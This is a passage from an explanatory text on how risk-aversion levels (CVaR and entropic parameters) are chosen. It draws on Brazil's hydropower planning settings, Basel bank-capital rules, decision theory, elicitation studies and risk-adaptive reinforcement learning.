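|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | R$83 | R$178 | R$219 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2012 | R$103 | R$142 | R$154 | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 2013 | R$115 | R$132 | R$138 | 2.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
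| 2015 | R$106 | R$103 | R$103 | 3.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 2021 | R$99 | R$102 | R$99 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Introducing (50,25) more than doubles the marginal cost in the first year, while the reservoirs build up a reserve. The cost difference disappears by 2015, but the risk of a shortage stays much lower. The average annual risk from 2012 to 2021 falls from 2.3% to 0.9%. Using (20,20) instead would have raised the first-year cost by another R$41 and lowered the average risk only to about 0.8%. In this test, adding some risk aversion mattered far more than choosing between these two pairs.

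CPAMP also reran the planning for 2011 and 2012 with the new pair. The marginal cost rose by between R$50 and R$150 per megawatt-hour in most weeks. Storage was almost always higher in the Southeast, but it was lower in the Northeast in early 2011 and late 2012.

### Matching the models to the operators

The operators remained more cautious than the models. Abraceel, an association of energy traders, supported the change to (50,40) in 2017 because it would narrow the gap between the models' plans and actual operation, though it doubted that this was the final solution. CPAMP (2022) notes that a resolution of October 2021 made closing this gap an official aim, so that the models' risk aversion would match that of the operating policy, including any extra measures taken to keep the supply secure.

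CMSE, the power sector's monitoring committee, had also asked for permanently higher reservoir storage and a transition with little effect on tariffs (CPAMP, 2022). CPAMP could have raised λ again, but it prioritised simulations with α = 25%, which it thought represented the system better. One objection raised in a consultation was that the pairs of α and λ under study had not appeared in the previous year's consultation document (CPAMP, 2022).

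By contrast, the official recommendation of (15,40) for 2025, reproduced in Abraceel's *Alterações dos modelos computacionais para 2025* (2024), was meant to bring the hybrid version of NEWAVE close to the risk aversion of the old one. The hybrid version represents hydropower plants in more detail than the old one, which combines reservoirs into groups, and Miguel (2025) explains that (25,35) turned out to be too permissive in the new model. In the example above, the change raises the value of water from R$219 to R$320, although the authorities did not intend to become more cautious. The same pair can produce quite different behaviour in two models, even when both describe the same rivers and power plants.

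Expansion planners still use the old model with (25,35). Over four test scenarios, the hybrid model at (15,40) gives average storage 0.8 percentage points lower than the old model and a marginal cost in the Southeast about R$52 lower, so the two settings are only roughly equivalent.

### The 2026 sweep

The most detailed comparison of risk settings is in CT PMO/PLD's *Avaliação do nível de aversão ao risco nos modelos computacionais* (2026). It keeps α at 15% and varies λ from 30% to 50%. It uses each pair of values to plan 2026 in four scenarios, which combine inflows at 60% or 80% of the long-term average with reservoirs that start either low, as in January 2021, or well stocked, as in January 2025. The next table shows the published figures, averaged over the four scenarios, relative to λ = 40%.

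| λ | Average storage | Thermal generation | Marginal cost per MWh, Southeast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −2.3 points | −813 MW | −R$60 |
| 35% | −1.3 points | −427 MW | −R$16 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45% | +2.4 points | +736 MW | +R$103 |
| 50% | +4.2 points | +1,479 MW | +R$263 |

Raising λ from 40% to 50% increases the marginal cost more than four times as much as raising it from 30% to 40%, while the gain in storage is less than twice as large. At least in terms of price, setting λ too high, and so being too cautious, is therefore much more expensive here than setting it too low by the same amount.

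The effect also depends heavily on the state of the system. The next table shows the effect of raising λ from 30% to 50%. Its last column gives the difference in yearly tariff costs between the most and least risk-averse pairs. These costs come from separate runs in which the authorities could also order extra thermal generation.

| Inflow and starting storage | Average storage | Thermal generation | Marginal cost per MWh, Southeast | Range of yearly tariff costs |
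|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, well stocked | +2.0 points | +886 MW | +R$147 | R$6.0 billion |
| 60%, well stocked | +11.8 points | +4,541 MW | +R$450 | R$16.8 billion |
| 80%, low | +6.8 points | +2,187 MW | +R$272 | R$11.3 billion |
| 60%, low | +5.3 points | +1,555 MW | +R$428 | R$4.6 billion |

The choice of λ matters most when a dry year begins with well-stocked reservoirs, because the operator can then either use the water or save it. In that case, tariff costs vary by R$16.8 billion depending on λ, which is about 6% of the distribution companies' expected revenue for the year. Tariff costs vary least when the reservoirs start low and little water arrives. A less averse model then leaves more thermal generation for the authorities to order, and consumers pay for it through a system charge instead of the spot price.

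These figures are yearly averages over many plants. Each plant switches abruptly at its own breakpoint, as in the R$300 example, so the total can change in fairly small steps. Some changes are also in the opposite direction from what would be expected. For example, in the driest scenario with low reservoirs, raising λ from 35% to 40% lowers the marginal cost by R$34. Part of this may be numerical error, because the runs stop after 50 iterations.

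The steps can be much larger on a single day. The plan for 15 January 2026 used about 3,000 to 5,000 MW more thermal power with (15,40) and (15,50) than with the other pairs. Five days earlier, even (15,50) had added only 500 to 1,000 MW for much of the day. The effect of the choice of λ may therefore go from small to very large within a few days.

CT PMO/PLD varied only λ because different values of α gave similar results once λ was adjusted. In a test starting in July with low reservoirs, the pairs (25,45), (20,40) and (15,40) all had thermal costs close to those of the existing setting. This suggests that changing α has largely the same effect as changing λ. But the comparison relies largely on averages over the simulated scenarios, and two pairs with the same average storage could perform differently in the worst droughts.

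### How the committee settled on a pair

To choose among the five pairs, CT PMO/PLD compared the thermal generation in each plan with a reference curve, which gives the amount of thermal power the system should use at each storage level in each month. A score of 100% means the model's thermal generation over the year equals the required amount. The final score is the average over the four scenarios.

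The pair (15,35) was the least risk-averse to reach 100%, while (15,40) scored about 106%. But CMSE had already asked for the existing level of risk aversion to be maintained, so the aim was to find the pair closest to the current setting. The closest match was (15,40), because the current setting already used that pair, with slightly different minimum storage levels and iteration limits.

The score can also hide a lack of caution because it averages over scenarios, so too much thermal generation in one can offset too little in another. In the two scenarios with well-stocked reservoirs, storage never fell below the curve, so the formula gives every pair at least 100%. Insufficient caution could be detected only in the other two scenarios.

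The reference curve also depends on a risk level. The grid operator built it from a dry inflow scenario selected from 2,000 simulated ones using a CVaR at 1%. A different percentage would have moved the curve and could have changed which pair reached 100%. Calibrating the model against the curve therefore leaves part of the choice of risk level to whoever sets the curve.

Of the 45 valid responses to a public consultation, 29 favoured (15,30), 11 favoured (15,40), 4 favoured (15,35) and 1 favoured (15,25). Supporters of (15,30) argued that it came closest to a score of 100% and avoided unnecessary costs. Supporters of (15,35) pointed out that it was the first pair to reach the target. Supporters of (15,40) wanted stable rules and a safety margin, and said the pair had worked well in 2025. Critics replied that (15,40) kept prices artificially high and had made them more volatile, but in its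 simulations CT PMO/PLD found no direct link between risk aversion and monthly volatility.

CMSE postponed its decision by a month so that the simulations could include power plants contracted in a March auction. With more capacity on the way, the models save less water now, which lowers the score. According to CT PMO/PLD's figures, the average for the current setting falls by about 10 points, which would take it from roughly 106% to 96%. One respondent's simulation showed a drop of only 2.6 points for (15,40). Whether a pair passes the test can therefore depend on which future power plants the model includes.

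On 10 June 2026, CMSE kept (15,40) for operation and pricing in 2027. The energy ministry's statement *CMSE define os parâmetros do nível de aversão ao risco* (MME, 2026) gives three reasons: the pair was closest to the existing level of risk aversion, it fitted actual operation, and keeping it would make the effects of recent model changes easier to observe. As evidence of the fit, the ministry cites a large fall in system charges in recent years.

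Lower charges show that the authorities have had to intervene less, but they are weak evidence that λ = 40% is right. A more risk-averse model moves fuel costs from the charge into the spot price, so λ = 50% should lower the charge even further. The committee's argument for stability is stronger. Companies sign contracts and build power plants based on expected prices, so frequent changes to the pair disrupt their plans even if each new pair is slightly better than the last.

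### From value at risk to expected shortfall

Bank regulators also based their new risk level on the old one. For two decades, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, had used value at risk at 99% to set capital for trading losses. Its 2016 standard replaced this with expected shortfall at 97.5%, which is CVaR at α = 0.025.

The Committee replaced value at risk with expected shortfall because value at risk does not capture tail risk, the size of losses beyond the cut-off. The new level of 97.5% was meant to capture a broadly similar amount of risk to the old level of 99%. For normally distributed losses with a mean of zero, value at risk at 99% is 2.33 standard deviations and expected shortfall at 97.5% is 2.34. Expected shortfall at 99% would have been 2.67, about 15% higher than the old measure even for portfolios without unusual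 tails.

The two measures differ more when large losses are more common. For a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails than the normal, they are 2.62 and 2.91 standard deviations. A bank with such losses would need about 11% more capital under the new measure, not counting any other changes in the rules.

The 97.5% level therefore keeps the requirement nearly the same when losses are normally distributed and raises it when they have heavy tails. This is a sensible way to replace one measure with another if the old level was acceptable, but if 99% was too strict or too lenient for normally distributed losses, so is 97.5%.

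## Whether any rule can fix the risk level

The Basel Committee chose 97.5% because it roughly matched the old 99%, and Brazil's authorities kept (15,40) because it was closest to the existing setting. Both methods work only when there is an earlier level to match. Other rules try to derive α or β from axioms, from people's answers and choices, from possible errors in the model, or from the agent's own experience. Each rules out some options but still requires someone to choose a number or make a judgement.

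### What axioms settle

An axiom here is a condition that any reasonable risk measure should meet. The best-known set, from a 1999 paper by Philippe Artzner and colleagues, defines a coherent risk measure. A return that is never lower than another must score at least as high. Adding a sure amount must raise the score by that amount, and doubling the return must double the score. Two pooled risks must never score worse than the sum of their separate scores.

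The last condition rules out value at risk. Suppose each of two independent loans loses 100 with probability 4%. At α = 0.05, each loan has a value at risk of 0. The chance that at least one fails is 7.8%, so together they have a value at risk of −100, and diversifying appears to create risk. Under CVaR, each loan scores −80 and the pair scores −103, which is better than −160, the sum of their separate scores.

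CVaR meets all four conditions for coherence at every α above 0 and up to 1. So does any weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. Coherence is therefore a reason to choose CVaR over value at risk, but not a reason to choose an α of 0.05 over 0.5.

Another requirement is time consistency, which means that if one option will score at least as high as another whatever happens in the next step, it should score at least as high now. Static CVaR is not time consistent. In the example with two coins from the first section, the best plan at α = 0.5 is to gamble on the second coin if the first pays 0. But after the first coin pays 0, the gamble has a CVaR of 0 and the sure payment has a CVaR of 4, so an agent that scores its options again at that point drops the plan and takes the sure payment.

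Marthe and colleagues cite a 2009 theorem by Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer. Under mild technical conditions, a time-consistent risk measure that depends only on the distribution of returns must be a certainty equivalent, meaning the sure amount that has the same expected utility as the gamble under some utility function. If adding a sure euro must raise the measure by exactly one euro, the utility function can only be linear or exponential. The only measures left are the entropic family, whose limits are the plain average and the worst case.

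This is a strong result because it selects one formula out of infinitely many. But the axioms hold for every β. Changing the currency changes β, so no axiom that doesn't depend on the currency could select a positive finite value.

A designer who requires both coherence and time consistency is left with two extreme risk levels. Coherence requires the score to double when the returns double, and among entropic scores only the plain average (β = 0) and the worst case (β → ∞) do this. Choosing a level between them means giving up one of the axioms.

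Philosophers have reached a similar position by another route. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Lara Buchak argues that rational people may differ in how much weight they give to the chance of doing better than the worst case. In her theory, a gamble is worth the utility of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. For the risky action that pays −20 with probability 10% and 10 otherwise, with utility equal to money, the value is

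−20 + r(0.9) × 30.

If Buchak's risk function r has r(0.9) = 0.9, the risky action's value is its mean, 7. The value is 4.3 with r(p) = p² and 1.9 with r(p) = p³. CVaR at α = 0.5 corresponds to r(0.9) = 0.8, which gives 4, the same as the safe action. Buchak places only loose limits on r, such as requiring that it not fall as the probability rises. Two rational people can therefore disagree about whether to choose the safe or the risky action, even if they agree on every probability and payoff.

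Defenders of expected utility object that people with such preferences may abandon their own plans, as the CVaR agent does with the second coin. If Buchak is right, though, no single α is correct for everyone, and the level should come from the people who bear the risk. The designer then needs a way to find out what they want.

### Asking the decision maker

The standard method in decision analysis is to ask the client. Analysts usually work with the risk tolerance R = 1/β, which has the advantage of being an amount of money. To estimate it, they can ask for the largest amount X at which the client would still accept a fair coin flip that wins X or loses X/2. For an exponential utility function, X is within 4% of R.

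Ronald Howard, who co-wrote the 1972 paper that started the field, gave rules of thumb for companies in *Decision Analysis: Practice and Promise* (1988). They set risk tolerance at about 6.4% of sales, 1.24 times net income or 15.7% of equity. Howard drew these rules from his work with companies, so they describe how much executives were willing to risk, without showing that this was the right amount.

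The three rules can disagree. A company with sales of $1 billion, net income of $20 million and equity of $500 million would have a risk tolerance of $64 million by the first rule, $25 million by the second and $79 million by the third. Suppose it can invest in a project that gains $60 million or loses $30 million with equal probability. The breakpoint is at R ≈ $62 million, so the company would accept the project under the first and third rules and reject it under the second.

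Analysts deal with this by checking whether the decision changes within the plausible range of R. If the board is confident that its tolerance is between $65 million and $80 million, the project is acceptable throughout that range and the board doesn't need an exact figure. If the range includes $62 million, the board at least knows it has to discuss whether its tolerance is above or below that amount. This is probably the most useful of the rules, and it suits a planner whose policy changes only at breakpoints. Someone still has to judge which levels are plausible.

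### The same person, measured six ways

Elicitation works only if people have a risk attitude that the questions can reveal. To test this, Andreas Pedroni and colleagues measured the risk preferences of 1,507 healthy adults with six behavioural methods and compared each person's results across the methods (*The Risk Elicitation Puzzle*, 2017).

A person's absolute level of risk-taking varied between the methods, and so did their rank among the participants. Fitting a standard psychological model of choice to the data did not remove the inconsistency, because the model's parameters varied too. This was partly because people used different decision strategies in different tasks. Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people may construct a risk preference when asked for it instead of reporting one they already have.

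In *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits* (2017), Renato Frey and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. They gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking, including questionnaires, behavioural tasks and reports of real activities such as smoking, and retested 109 of them six months later. They found a general factor of risk preference in people's self-reports that was stable over the six months and related to real risky activities. But the questionnaires correlated only weakly with the behavioural tasks.

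Someone still has to decide which method to use, because both have drawbacks. A questionnaire can reliably show that one client is more cautious than another, but its scale does not convert into α or β. A choice between gambles does convert, but the result depends on which gambles the designer uses.

### Small bets and large ones

Even consistent answers can lead to absurd risk levels when the stakes change, as Matthew Rabin showed in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000). Suppose someone would turn down a fair coin flip that loses $100 or gains $110, whatever their wealth. If they maximise expected utility, they must also turn down a fair coin flip that loses $1,000 or gains any amount, however large.

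If someone turns down the small bet, a dollar is worth at most 10/11 as much to them after gaining $110 as after losing $100. The same holds each time the starting point rises by $210. The value of an extra dollar therefore shrinks geometrically, and even an unlimited gain adds only a limited amount of utility.

This conclusion does not apply to most people, because their attitude to a small bet may depend on their wealth or because they do not maximise expected utility. An entropic agent's choices never depend on wealth, so the conclusion holds for it. If the agent turns down the small bet, its β is at least 0.00091 per dollar. At that β, it refuses any coin flip that could lose $763 or more, whatever the possible gain.

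Setting β from a large bet has the opposite effect. Someone who would barely accept a coin flip that loses $10,000 or gains $20,000 has a β of about 0.000048. An agent with that β accepts a coin flip that loses $100 or gains $101. A designer therefore has to set β from bets with stakes like those that matter in the task, and a task with both small and large stakes may have no suitable β.

CVaR avoids Rabin's result because it treats bets of all sizes alike. At α = 0.9, an agent turns down a coin flip that loses $100 or gains $110, but accepts one that loses $1,000 if the gain is above $1,250. At a conventional level such as α = 0.05, an agent offered a single bet refuses it whenever the chance of a loss is 5% or more, even if the loss is one dollar and the possible gain is a million. Hardly anyone would refuse that bet, so asking people about single bets is unlikely to produce a level of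 0.05.

### Inferring the level from behaviour

A designer could infer the risk level from what an experienced driver, trader or operator does, instead of asking about abstract gambles. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. Its main limitation is that behaviour in one environment only narrows the risk level to an interval, because the best policy is the same for every risk level between two breakpoints.

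In the problem built by Hau and colleagues, for example, the moderate gamble is optimal for α between 0.375 and 0.6875. An agent that takes it has a risk level somewhere in that range, and watching it repeat the choice would not narrow the range.

An observer can narrow down an agent's risk level α by changing the environment. The agent switches between the safe reward of 4 and the risky action at α = 5p, where p is the chance of losing 20, so the observer can move the switching point anywhere by changing p. If the agent refuses the risk at p = 0.1, its α is below 0.5, and a second test at p = 0.05 shows whether it is above or below 0.25. If each test halves the interval, seven tests determine α to within 0.01.

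Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) prove a general version of this in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*. Any two risk attitudes from a finite list of candidates lead to different choices in some environment, provided the outcomes can take at least three different values. With only a good and a bad outcome, everybody prefers the option with the lower chance of the bad one, so the choice can't distinguish between risk attitudes.

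Their method keeps a score for every candidate. After each answer, it calculates how much worse the chosen option is than the best one according to each candidate, and lowers that candidate's score accordingly. It then looks for the question on which the two highest-scoring candidates disagree most.

In one simulation, the agent's objective put a quarter of the weight on the mean and three quarters on CVaR at α = 0.7. The 36 candidates combined three cost functions, four values of α and three weights on the mean. Identifying the right candidate took up to 5,000 rounds with random questions and far fewer with designed ones. But Cheng and colleagues note that an automated investment adviser can't put hundreds of questions to a client. Raising a learning rate can produce a confident answer sooner, but setting it too high may produce the wrong one.

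They also prove that a single question can be enough if it has as many options as there are candidates and each option is best for exactly one candidate. Nobody knows whether one question can be enough when the observer must also learn how the agent values the outcomes. In problems with many steps, their method must also learn the agent's discount factor, which makes it slower. The agents in those problems use nested risk, so a risk level inferred there would not carry over to a static objective.

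All of these agents were simulated and never made a mistake. People get tired, or they choose almost at random when two options seem equally good. In *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liu and Wei (2026) allow for such errors by assuming only that the agent picks its preferred option more than half the time. Each answer then slightly shifts the candidates' probabilities instead of eliminating any candidate. The method also covers a wider range of objectives, including value at risk and measures of spread.

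In their simulations, about 100 questions were enough for a preliminary identification even when the agent gave the "wrong" answer 40% of the time. They also prove that the error eventually falls exponentially with the number of questions, but this guarantee is of little practical use, so the case for the method depends on the simulations. With the settings of their experiments, 19 candidates and an agent that answers correctly 90% of the time, the bound becomes meaningful only after more than 100 billion questions.

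The designer still has to write the list of candidates. In one test, the simulated client used CVaR at α = 0.05, but the most averse CVaR level on the list was 0.10, so the method settled on 0.10. Liu and colleagues describe this as close to the true preference. However, the two levels lead to different choices between the safe and the risky action whenever p is between 0.01 and 0.02. At p = 0.015, the client would refuse the risk, but a planner working for that client at α = 0.10 would take it.

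A longer list would reduce this error but make the search harder. Liu and colleagues show that any question's power to distinguish two candidates has an upper limit proportional to the square of the distance between them. By their measure of distance, the limit for distinguishing α = 0.10 from 0.12 is one ninth of the limit for distinguishing 0.05 from 0.10.

Both methods assume that the person has a single true risk level, so neither can show that one exists. They move towards some entry on the list even when no entry is right. The results of Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people's inconsistency is more than random error around a fixed level. If a client is cautious in one kind of task and bold in another, the level a method finds will depend on the mix of questions.

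### A budget for errors in the model

A designer can also set α from how wrong the model might be, without asking about attitudes to risk. Chow and colleagues prove that CVaR at α = 1/η equals the mean return under the worst errors in the transition probabilities that make no complete path more than η times as likely as the model predicts. Maximising CVaR at α = 0.05 therefore guards against errors that make bad episodes up to 20 times as likely as the model predicts.

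For example, a risk-neutral agent choosing between the safe and the risky action stops taking the risk once p exceeds 0.2. When p = 0.01, the breakpoint is at α = 0.05 because the worst error within the budget at that level raises p to exactly 0.2.

A designer can therefore choose α from data. Suppose the risky action has led to one disaster in 100 trials. The estimate of p is then 1%, but the upper 95% confidence limit is 4.7%. To protect against an underestimate that large, the designer sets η to 4.7 and α to about 0.21. With 10 disasters in 1,000 trials, the limit falls to 1.7% and α rises to 0.59. The agent becomes less cautious as the evidence improves, which seems right if caution is meant to guard against ignorance.

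But the designer now has to choose a confidence level. Raising it from 95% to 99% puts the limit for one disaster in 100 trials at 6.5% and lowers α from 0.21 to 0.15. A confidence level may be easier to discuss than α, but it is just as much a convention.

In longer problems, the budget also depends on the number of steps. If every transition probability could be 10% too low, a 10-step path could be 2.6 times as likely as the model predicts (α = 0.39), and a 50-step path could be 117 times as likely (α = 0.0085). But a budget of 117 also allows a single step to be wrong by a factor of 117 while all the others are correct, which is a very different error from the one the designer had in mind.

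Even if someone can justify the budget, the rule has two limits. The errors only multiply probabilities, so an event with zero probability in the model keeps zero probability at every α. The rule also gives α = 1 when the model is known to be exact, but a patient who knows the true odds of an operation may still want to avoid the worst outcome, and a budget for errors can't represent that preference.

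### Letting α choose β

A designer who has settled on α can use it to find β. The link is a classical inequality, the Chernoff bound. For any target T and any β > 0,

P(X ≤ T) ≤ exp(βT) × E[exp(−βX)].

Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for T gives T = Ent_β[X] + ln(α)/β. Each β thus guarantees that the return falls to T or below with probability at most α. The highest such T is the entropic value at risk (EVaR) defined earlier, so EVaR uses the β that gives the strongest guarantee.

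For the policy in the first section that returns −10, 0, 10 or 20 with probabilities of 5%, 15%, 50% and 30%, this gives:

| α | β that EVaR selects | EVaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | −5.4 | −2.5 |
| 0.05 | No finite value | −10 | −10 |

The selected β depends on the policy, so it can differ between policies for the same problem. For a normally distributed return with standard deviation σ, β is √(2 ln(1/α))/σ, or 2.45/σ at α = 0.05. A policy whose return has a standard deviation of 2 is then scored with a β of 1.22, and one with a standard deviation of 10 is scored with a β of 0.245.

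The designer still has to choose α, and can't reuse a CVaR level unchanged, because EVaR is usually more cautious at the same α. Under a normal distribution, EVaR at α = 0.05 is as cautious as CVaR at about 0.019. In the table, the gap is much larger at α = 0.5, where EVaR is almost five points lower than CVaR. Marthe and colleagues note that the bound is tighter when returns have light tails and the task gives many different rewards.

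### Adapting the level during training

Some researchers let the agent adjust α as it learns. Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, base the level on how unfamiliar the current situation is. Their method, ARA, uses two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to predict its output in the states the agent visits. In a familiar state the prediction is good, and in a new one it is poor. With u for the prediction error divided by its running average, the agent uses

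α = exp(−u).

In a perfectly familiar state α is 1. At average unfamiliarity it is 0.37, and at three times the average it is 0.05.

Schubert and colleagues ran a small test on a grid with lava and wind to show why a fixed level is inadequate. Under one new wind direction, the agent fell into the lava least often with α = 0.1, and under another with α = 0.9. They conclude that users cannot easily find the right α even in such a simple task. But the evidence is weak, because they tested each level on only 100 episodes. Failure rates ranged from 22% to 33% in one wind direction and from 34% to 49% in the other, which are gaps of 11 and 15 points. If all ten levels were equally good, chance alone would produce gaps of about 14 and 15 points.

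The experiments with simulated robots are more convincing. Schubert and colleagues trained a four-legged robot and a one-legged hopping robot while the friction and the weight of the body varied by up to 20% between episodes. They compared ARA with a risk-neutral agent and with fixed levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, using five seeds each:

- On the four-legged robot, ARA's final return was at least 14% higher than that of any other agent. Among the fixed levels, 0.25 did best, and 0.75 reached only about 60% of ARA's return.
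- On the hopping robot, the order of the fixed levels was reversed. ARA did about as well as 0.75, the best of them.
- On a two-legged robot crossing rough ground, ARA cut the failure rate by a factor of 4 compared with the risk-neutral agent and by a factor of 7 compared with fixed levels. The agents with α = 0.5 and 0.75 earned higher returns, however.

Adaptation therefore helped where no fixed level suited both robots. But in an easier walking task, the risk-neutral agent earned more reward than ARA. And when friction and weight did not change, the agent in some runs on the four-legged robot became so cautious that it explored too little.

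With the formula α = exp(−u), the user no longer has to choose α, but someone still has to choose how to convert unfamiliarity, u, into α, and the results depend on that choice. Schubert and colleagues also tried 1 − u and 1 − u². On the four-legged robot with changing conditions, both versions hardly improved after the first 200,000 steps.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DRL-ORA*, replace this curve with an optimisation. Their agent trains several networks to estimate the value of each action, and the spread of the estimates measures how little the agent knows. At each step, the method chooses the α at which the risk-adjusted estimate would have changed least over training so far. This is meant to keep the agent's judgement stable while it learns.

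They tested the method on a simulated small drone that has to reach a target among obstacles. The table shows the results of 500 test flights, with the remaining flights in the last column:

| Number of obstacles | Agent | Reached the target | Collided | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fixed α = 0.5 | 88% | 5% | 7% |
| 2 | Fixed α = 1 | 88% | 4% | 8% |
| 2 | DRL-ORA | 92% | 6% | 2% |
| 6 | Fixed α = 0.5 | 70% | 15% | 15% |
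| 6 | Fixed α = 1 | 74% | 10% | 16% |
| 6 | DRL-ORA | 81% | 13% | 6% |
| 12 | Fixed α = 0.5 | 48% | 32% | 20% |
| 12 | Fixed α = 1 | 52% | 25% | 23% |
| 12 | DRL-ORA | 64% | 28% | 8% |

At every density, DRL-ORA reached the target most often but collided slightly more often than the risk-neutral drone. Nearly all of the improvement came from flights that would otherwise have ended with neither a success nor a crash.

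Two of the other tasks show even more clearly that the gain has little to do with risk attitudes. In pole balancing, the best policy is the same at every α. Yet a hand-set schedule that raised α from 0.1 to 0.9 and then lowered it again beat every fixed level that Wu and colleagues tried, and DRL-ORA did better still. In the other task, the agent packs items into a knapsack of limited capacity, and chance plays no part. A perfectly trained agent would therefore pack the same items at α = 0.1 and α = 1, but α = 1 did clearly better. In these tasks, α controls how the agent explores, and a better α speeds up learning.

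Both methods adjust caution only to what the agent doesn't yet know. Once the agent knows its environment well, ARA moves α towards 1, even if disasters are still possible. In DRL-ORA, the experimenters chose a risk-neutral attitude to chance outcomes by hand and fixed the lowest α the agent could use at 0.1. A surgeon or grid operator who wants to avoid known risks would still have to choose a risk level.

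### Choosing a policy by its outcomes

The last rule avoids choosing a level in advance. Marthe and colleagues propose computing the whole optimality front and then picking a policy by what it does. In their inventory problem, the store's owner would see 20 policies, each with its chance of earning less than a given amount and its average profit in bad periods. The owner would not need to know which β produced each one.

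This has two advantages over the other rules. The owner judges profits and bankruptcies instead of a parameter that, as Marthe and colleagues admit, is hard to interpret. The front also shows exactly where the decision changes, so the decision analyst can easily check whether all defensible risk levels lie between the same two breakpoints. If they do, the choice among them doesn't change the decision.

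The owner still has to say which outcomes matter. Marthe and colleagues give the example of a farmer who fears a poor harvest. The farmer can ask how likely a harvest below 2 tons is, or what harvest they can count on with 90% confidence. The farmer must choose a target in tons for the first question and a probability for the second.

The choice can be very sensitive to such a target. In the problem by Hau and colleagues, all three actions are on the front. These are the chances that each leaves the episode's return at or below a given target:

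| Action in the decision state | Target −200 | Target −50 | Target 100 | Target 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Moderate gamble | 0% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Large gamble | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 62.5% |

The sure action is best for a target of −50, but the large gamble is best for a target of 100, even though it can lose 600 and the sure action can't lose anything. Someone who asks for the policy least likely to miss a target may therefore get the riskiest one because the target was too high.

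A target makes sense when something definite happens at that value, such as a bankruptcy, a breached contract or an empty reservoir. The number then comes from the situation rather than from a theory of risk. If there is no such value, someone has to weigh a better average against a worse tail, and the front shows only the tradeoff each policy makes between them.
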